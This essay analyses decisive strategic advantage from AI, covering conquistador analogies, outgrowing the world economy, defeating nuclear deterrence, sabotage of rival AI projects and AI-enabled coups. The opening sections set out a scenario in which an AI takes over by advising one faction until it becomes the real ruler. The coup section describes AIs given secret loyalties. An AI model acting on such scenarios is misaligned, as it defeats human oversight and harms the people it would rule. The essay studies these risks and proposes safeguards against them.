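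The exact size of Cortés's force is uncertain. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook, puts it at 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, while Kokotajlo puts it at about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. By either count, it was tiny compared with an empire of several million people.

Kokotajlo doesn't think steel, horses and gunpowder explain the result. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage, ruled through him for a time, and used local conflicts to find allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with Cortés's allies.

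He concludes that an AI could take over by advising one human faction and gradually becoming the real ruler, so a takeover might not look like a war between people and robots. He also concludes that the AI might need only somewhat better planning and persuasion than its opponents, not the ability to talk anyone into anything.

#### Disease and local allies

Many historians give disease a much larger role. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and mattered as much as military resources and strategy. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post claimed that disease had weakened local societies even before Cortés arrived.

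Kokotajlo replied that smallpox came with a second Spanish force, which the governor had sent to arrest Cortés. By the time the disease reached Tenochtitlán, Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage, and the emperor was dead. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the final battle was still intense. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports that reading some history books did not change his overall opinion.

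His reply is convincing about the timing but less so about the importance of disease. If an epidemic destroyed nine tenths of an empire's strength, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. But an empire that has lost many of its leaders may be unable to use the strength it has left. Pizarro also arrived during an epidemic and a civil war, and an AI couldn't count on such good timing unless it caused the chaos itself.

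The local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a few hundred men conquered an empire. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, roughly 1% of his army. This was largely a war between the peoples of Mexico. Kokotajlo accepts this and answers that an AI would have human allies too. But the Spanish ended up in charge despite being 1% of the army, and that needs explaining. The Aztecs' enemies presumably did not know that they were helping a much more dangerous power.

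We can learn little from the conquests about what a lead of a few months could achieve. Europe and Asia had developed steel weapons, gunpowder and cavalry over many centuries, and the Americas had none of them. Afonso is a better comparison, because some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He succeeded without the help of an epidemic, but he wanted only to hold strategic ports, which is far less than ruling India or Persia.

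Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked three men who happened to be lucky. He predicted from the first two that there would be a similar case elsewhere, looked for one, and only then learned about Afonso. This makes it less likely that luck is the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how often small forces succeed against opponents who know what to expect. Another commenter asks why we don't see more such takeovers today. One suggested answer is that international law or a leading power might punish the attempt.

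### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought examines whether one country could get a decisive advantage just by growing until everyone else's economy was tiny in comparison, without attacking its rivals or breaking any international norm.

Industrialization is a historical model for the idea. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that countries that industrialized pulled far ahead of the rest, and discusses whether AI could have a similar effect. Some of these gaps are still growing. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, from the funder Coefficient Giving.

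Whether a country could outgrow everyone else within a few years is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Let the ratio be the leader's output divided by the rest of the world's:

years needed = ln(final ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ ln(leader's growth factor ÷ rivals' growth factor)

A country with 25% of world output produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach a 99% share, it would have to produce 99 times as much as the rest, a 297-fold increase in that ratio. This would take about 25 years if its output grew 30% a year while the rest of the world's grew 3%, and about 9 years if its output doubled every year.

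| Leader's growth per year | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16.7 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

Even growth of 10% a year, which is extremely fast for a rich country, would take most of a century. Christiano calculates that a small team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would raise its output to around $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world economy. One commenter objects that the team wouldn't need half of all output, since dominating a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces, might be enough.

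#### If rivals copy the leader

The table assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% throughout. If it instead copies the leader's technology after a delay and then grows just as fast, the leader's share stops rising at that point.

| Delay before rivals catch up in growth | Leader's final share at 30% growth | Leader's final share at 100% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 26% | 29% |
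| 2 years | 35% | 56% |
| 4 years | 46% | 83% |

The leader gains almost nothing if its rivals are four months behind, which is about the recent lag between the best closed and open AI models. If the lag were as long as the nuclear monopoly and output doubled every year, the leader would have most of the world economy.

Forethought considers the strongest objection to its argument to be that rivals could copy the leader. They can train their AI on the leader's answers, steal its plans, or take apart its robots and chips. OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computation. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. For example, an American AI could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories, but those robots would then be in Germany.

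To stop this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought thinks a group that had seized power in a coup, or a bloc of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, might try. The United States currently restricts exports of AI chips, but the White House also hopes to achieve global dominance by exporting technology, including some that a country trying to outgrow the world would keep at home.

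#### If growth depends on size

Forethought's main argument doesn't rely on a fixed growth rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets the overall speed. If two economies have 60% and 40% of world output and both follow this equation, the larger one's share reaches 99% by the time its output has grown almost 200-fold and the smaller one's has tripled. This happens even if both start at the same time. The equation can describe only a limited period, because output becomes infinite after a finite time.

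Size favors the leader only if the leader is larger than everyone else combined. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the other 75%, those countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But Britain started with a small share and took many decades. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so they could start sooner as a bloc.

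No country can make everything it needs. If the United States had to recreate the foreign parts of the chip industry, its output might fall sharply at first. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, so each share of total output stays the same. A leader with more than half of total output could get a favorable trade agreement by threatening to stop trading, or it could reduce trade gradually.

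Members of a winning bloc might also worry that they would be next. If 51 people out of 100 equals could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop allies who share an ideology, or a single country, because its government could prevent a split.

#### Physical limits

In the example with output doubling every year, the leader's economy grows to almost 400 times its original size. It would need vastly more energy, materials and machines, unless it used far less of them per unit of output. Large power plants and chip factories now take years to build, so construction would have to become much faster before the whole economy could double every year.

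*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. So a leader could be decades ahead in software for some time before its factories grew much.

A single company would need to grow even more. Forethought estimates that the world has $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. If a company bought $1 trillion of it and doubled its stock every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates one doubling a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years to match today's total. Its rivals would probably have caught up in AI long before then. Forethought has since added that a company might double its stock faster if it first went through a software intelligence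 explosion, but still calls the whole scenario unlikely.

Growth on Earth must eventually slow, which would give other countries a chance to catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that expanded into space and claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could make its lead permanent. Forethought isn't sure whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything or only about 60%.

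Forethought concludes, with low confidence, that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is more confident, because AIs would replace the people who now leak secrets, and a country further into an intelligence explosion would be harder to hack. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strict trade embargo. That condition may well not hold, because countries that could see themselves becoming irrelevant would have a strong reason to do either.

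## Whether an AI lead could overcome deterrence and countermeasures

A country outgrowing the rest of the world would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. In an 80,000 Hours interview (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that wealth doesn't overcome it. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea, yet they have little power to make either country give way on the issues it cares about most. A leader with 99% of world output would have a 99-fold advantage over everyone else combined, which is smaller than the existing advantage over North Korea.

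To dominate nuclear-armed rivals, an AI leader would have to defeat a second strike, meaning a rival's nuclear retaliation. It could do so by destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), stopping the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons, or shooting down the missiles after launch.

### Faster research, slower construction

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went on patrol, detection research would be 50 years ahead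 of where planners had expected it to be by the end of that submarine's service life.

The tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues say that very few studies have measured AI's effect on science and that nobody has a sound way to project it.

A navy that learns how to detect submarines must still design and manufacture the sensors, place them around the oceans and check that they work. Suppose a detection network needs 10 years of research and 8 years of construction and testing. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 18 years to 9, because construction and testing would still take 8. AI might shorten the construction too, but the rival would have years to respond and could see much of the work. Armed forces then have to learn to use the new equipment. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact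 depends mainly on this assimilation.

| What the leader has to defeat | Design work AI might speed up | What still takes time | What the rival can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submarines | Picking out faint signals from many sensors | Building satellites, underwater drones and sensor networks | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarine noise |
| Mobile missiles | Recognizing launchers in satellite images | Adding satellites and fast, accurate weapons | Use netting, decoys and faster trucks |
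| Missiles in flight | Designing interceptors, telling warheads from decoys | Building and testing thousands of interceptors | Add missiles and decoys, use torpedoes |
| Command systems | Finding software flaws | Getting into many separate networks unnoticed | Keep backups, give orders in advance |

#### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because radar barely works through seawater, and the ocean distorts and drowns out the little sound they make. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining weak evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of the wakes they leave on the surface. Pruet and colleagues add that AI is beginning to help in the search for better superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

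*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a system that a country leading in AI might build to track submarines. Radar satellites would look for wakes, and satellites with lasers would search down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States is developing a constellation of radar satellites and plans to launch the first in 2028.

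Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some would have to operate close to Russia or China, which could sabotage them. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If AI sped up detection research tenfold, 20 years of ordinary research would take two, although the leader would still have to build the drones.

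#### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is already good at recognizing objects in images, and the United States probably collects far more data than its analysts can examine. The satellites are already in orbit, so a better program could be useful soon after its developers finished it. A software lead would therefore probably help sooner against these trucks than against submarines.

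How much satellite images help an attacker depends on how recent they are. Half an hour after a satellite photographs a truck that drives at 50 kilometers per hour, the truck could be anywhere within 25 kilometers, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometers. After ten minutes, the area is only about 220 square kilometers. Public studies of such attacks mostly assume that the attacker covers the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area needs fewer of them. But the area grows with the square of the truck's speed, so a rival could quadruple it without advanced AI by making its trucks twice as fast.

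#### Missile defense

A leader with good missile defenses could still succeed if its first strike missed a few enemy weapons. The defenses would have less than 30 minutes to track missiles traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

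Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make such projects affordable. He compares what each side pays:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of stopping one more weapon ÷ cost of one more weapon

If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the cost ratio is 10, and the defender can't afford to keep up. Pimpale then imagines that AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The ratio falls to 0.1, and defense becomes cheaper than attack.

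That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts they will fall only tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the ratio to 1, so the two sides would have to spend equal amounts. A much richer leader could still win that race, but it would be expensive.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. The two rocket launch companies he examined spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching the rockets. If AI eliminated the first two costs, the total would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects AI to reduce production costs considerably, because engineering and testing make up much of the price of components. He also expects larger savings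 on military equipment, which involves more paperwork.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. Leading Chinese models have recently been about eight months behind American ones, so China could probably start cutting its own costs long before the United States finished the interceptors.

#### Command systems

A leader could attack the system that controls the weapons rather than the weapons themselves. In the United States, that control system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries also have command bunkers 700 meters underground. AI doesn't help an attacker against these because the difficulty is reaching them, not finding them.

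Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might at least delay retaliation while it hunted for the remaining weapons. But it would have to stay inside some of the rival's best-protected networks, and the rival might interpret its presence as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real networks, so it would have to build a copy from whatever it knew about them.

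Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear strike if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

### How certain would the attacker have to be?

An attacker that can find most of a rival's weapons may still be a long way from finding all of them. Suppose the rival has 6 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers:

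chance of destroying everything = (chance of destroying each target)^106

| Chance for each target | Chance of destroying all 106 | Average number left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 34% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

A 99% chance of finding and destroying each target would not be enough for the fairly content government in the earlier example, which needed a better than 80% chance of success. The calculation also treats each miss as independent, but one good decoy design might fool the attacker's sensors many times.

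Missing even one submarine could lead to great destruction. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a defense that stopped 95% of them would still let ten through.

The attacker would also have to know that its success rate was 99.9%. To be 95% confident of this, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. It could practice finding its own submarines and secretly track its rival's, but it couldn't rehearse destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once. AI could simulate the attack millions of times, but the simulations would include only the countermeasures the attacker knew about.

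The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, slightly less confidently, that a large technological lead would probably make a first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

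According to Winter-Levy, many academics believe that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI would matter much more if damage limitation is the goal, because it could make partial success more likely even if it never made complete success certain.

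Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could also make an attack more acceptable to the attacker's leaders. Low-yield weapons that landed within meters of their targets might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. But the attacker would also have to consider nuclear powers other than its target. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive advantage as the ability to disable all other states' arsenals simultaneously.

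### Openings the rival can't see

An attacker might still get a temporary opportunity. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. The advantage was never large enough for a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it shows that a nuclear power can be slow to correct a weakness.

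Such an opening depends on the leader improving faster than its rival adapts. Winter-Levy points out that AI could make it harder for the rival to judge whether it is keeping up. Filling the oceans with sensors or building thousands of interceptors gives rivals years of warning, but getting better at analyzing data a country already collects may give them none. A secret software lead would therefore be most dangerous when the leader already has the necessary satellites and weapons.

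Extra computing power could work in the same way. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. For a country with a large hardware overhang, this measure would show whether the chips could help in a crisis lasting only weeks.

Rivals might respond to an advantage that doesn't exist. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND report, based on workshops the year before, warning that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could make a country feel much less secure. A commentary from LawAI predicts that countries whose deterrent was threatened would turn to high-risk strategies to preserve it. They might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or keep their launchers constantly on the move.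 These steps make a first strike less likely to succeed, but they also increase the risk of an accident.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A worried rival could also attack the AI project before it produced any weapons. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the earlier proposal that Plan A resembles, relies on this threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat already deters countries from trying to dominate the world through AI. For this deterrence to work, rivals have to see the project, judge it threatening, be able to sabotage it and keep the sabotage from turning into a war.

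#### Can rivals see the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be fairly easy. They say one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites would easily find a huge national project in the desert.

A picture of a data center doesn't show how fast the AI inside it is improving. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make important discoveries in data centers with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Small groups have hidden important discoveries before. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years until others published the idea. Even OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face.

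Hendrycks and colleagues answer that countries could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that an AI inspector might examine a project's code and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits, without revealing any secrets.

Poor information makes MAIM less reliable, but it may also lead to more attacks. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if its rival came to dominate it, and that sabotage costs 10 units and works half the time. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

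chance that the project is dangerous × 0.5 × 100 > 10

The country should therefore attack if the chance is above 20%. Now suppose that 5% of large AI projects are dangerous, and that its spies raise the alarm about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous is about 30%:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

The country would attack, and 70% of the projects it attacked would be harmless. If inspections reduced false alarms from 10% to 1%, only about a fifth of the attacks would hit harmless projects. The numbers are invented, but they show how a country can act sensibly on poor information and still usually attack harmless projects.

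For this reason, Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Racing also gives them a reason to hide what they are doing, so a race may well be fast without being transparent.

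#### Would they consider it threatening enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country loses if a rival builds superintelligence first, because the rival could either use it to dominate others or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

Pruet and colleagues say that whether an AI lead could overcome deterrence and countermeasures depends on how abruptly AI improves. If its benefits come gradually, a lagging country has little reason to start a conflict over them. If one more step could give the leader a decisive advantage, the lagging country has a much stronger reason to attack first. Beliefs about AI's benefits also matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

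Fearon's conclusion weakens this premise. A nuclear power may attack a rival that is getting ahead in AI if it expects to lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, but it has less to fear from the rival's lead if it expects to keep that ability. Anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence will survive should therefore expect MAIM to be less reliable.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are mixed evidence on whether states would use force to stop a rival's program. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals.

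#### Can they sabotage it?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Spies learn how the project works.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states probably wouldn't need missiles to sabotage a rival's AI project. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so a developer might not notice the interference. Burying a data center to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

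Sabotage might not gain the rival much time, though. If a leader's compute normally quadruples every year, destroying half of its chips would set it back six months, and setting it back two years would require destroying about 94% of them. Trained models and algorithms are also easy to copy to a safe place. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained very capable AIs. Covert sabotage of a training run could work better than destroying chips if it made researchers give up on a good idea, but the saboteur would have trouble telling whether they had given up on one.

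Researchers also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues favor agreements not to fortify data centers, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons. If they are right, a country could be safe without winning the race or stopping anyone else. But better protection would make it harder for other countries to stop a project that was about to get out of control.

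#### Would the conflict stay limited?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means and to build data centers far from cities. These measures would help most with open attacks. Covert sabotage is harder to fit into a system of deterrence, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and covert sabotage works best when nobody notices. Karl Mueller, also writing in the 2025 collection, points out that a country can't credibly threaten to punish an attack if it can't tell who carried it out. It might blame the wrong country or mistake an equipment failure for sabotage.

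RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but if they choose only once, they end up sabotaging each other. The invented payoffs below have this structure, with the American result first in each cell and the Chinese result second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
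| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage gives a country one more point than holding back, whatever the other country does. The two countries can still cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly and each would answer one act of sabotage with sabotage in every later round. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. A government that expects AGI to end the contest soon will put that chance much lower, so talk of the contest ending soon could itself make sabotage more likely.

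In this model, both countries keep carrying out sabotage, so the threat of it doesn't lead to a quiet standoff. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. This approach depends on each side believing the other's promises, so hidden AI progress would undermine it too.

### Cyberattacks without a war

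A leader might try to win without giving anyone a clear reason to use nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact. Power and water systems often run old software that is hard to update, so an attacker needs only one flaw the operators have missed. The victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons if it knew or guessed who was responsible.

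The UK AI Security Institute's tests, including the simulated 32-step attack on a company, are evidence that AI has become much better at the necessary skills and can carry out long attacks. But disabling a country is a very different task. A simulated company is one network, and testers can start again after a failure. An attacker trying to disable a country would have to enter many unfamiliar networks, stay in them unnoticed and make its attacks take effect at about the same time. The defenders would also have AI to look for flaws and could restore systems from backups. In the July incident, hundreds of agents broke into a real company, but Hugging Face cut them off within about two days.

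Better planning could give an attacker another advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps that look harmless until several moves later. If a trap is visible only to an AI that plans at least eight moves ahead, one that plans seven will miss it. A small difference in computing power could therefore give one side a sudden advantage. This would probably matter more in supply problems and negotiations than in overcoming deterrence, because a defender with a secure second strike can lose many of these contests and still retaliate.

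An attacker could also take power from a rival so gradually that no single step seemed worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists this among the ways to avoid retaliation, along with influencing the rival's leaders through persuasion. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against small losses, but governments can eventually notice a pattern. Winter-Levy says that economic sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations have a very mixed record of forcing nuclear powers to change course on issues they care about.

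### Seizing power inside one country

Nuclear weapons protect a country from other countries, but not from its own leaders or the companies that build its AI. A small group seeking to take over the government of a nuclear power would not need to locate the country's nuclear-armed submarines, as a foreign attacker would.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, explains why AI could make it easier to seize power. Anyone attempting this normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse. If AI systems did their work, a takeover might need very few people. The study describes three main dangers. A head of government could replace people with AIs loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI developer could give AIs a secret loyalty that remained when other institutions used them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to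 plan the takeover, develop weapons or hack their opponents.

Secrecy matters more in these scenarios than spare hardware or a long lead over foreign rivals. A company whose best model was only two months ahead of its competitors could supply the AI for a whole army. If that AI were secretly loyal to a group of plotters, comparing its capabilities with those of other models would not reveal it. The plotters would still have to wait until the armed forces or the government depended heavily on AI. Until then, officials could refuse orders, courts could rule against the plotters, and rival agencies might use AIs from another developer.

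In the meantime, governments can buy AI from several companies, have independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and make sure that no single official or executive can use the most powerful systems without others knowing. These precautions are much cheaper than missile defense, but they depend on the cooperation of some of the people they are supposed to restrain.

A successful coup would give the group control of one country, including its AI companies and nuclear weapons. To dominate the rest of the world, the group would still have to overcome the second-strike capability of every other nuclear power.
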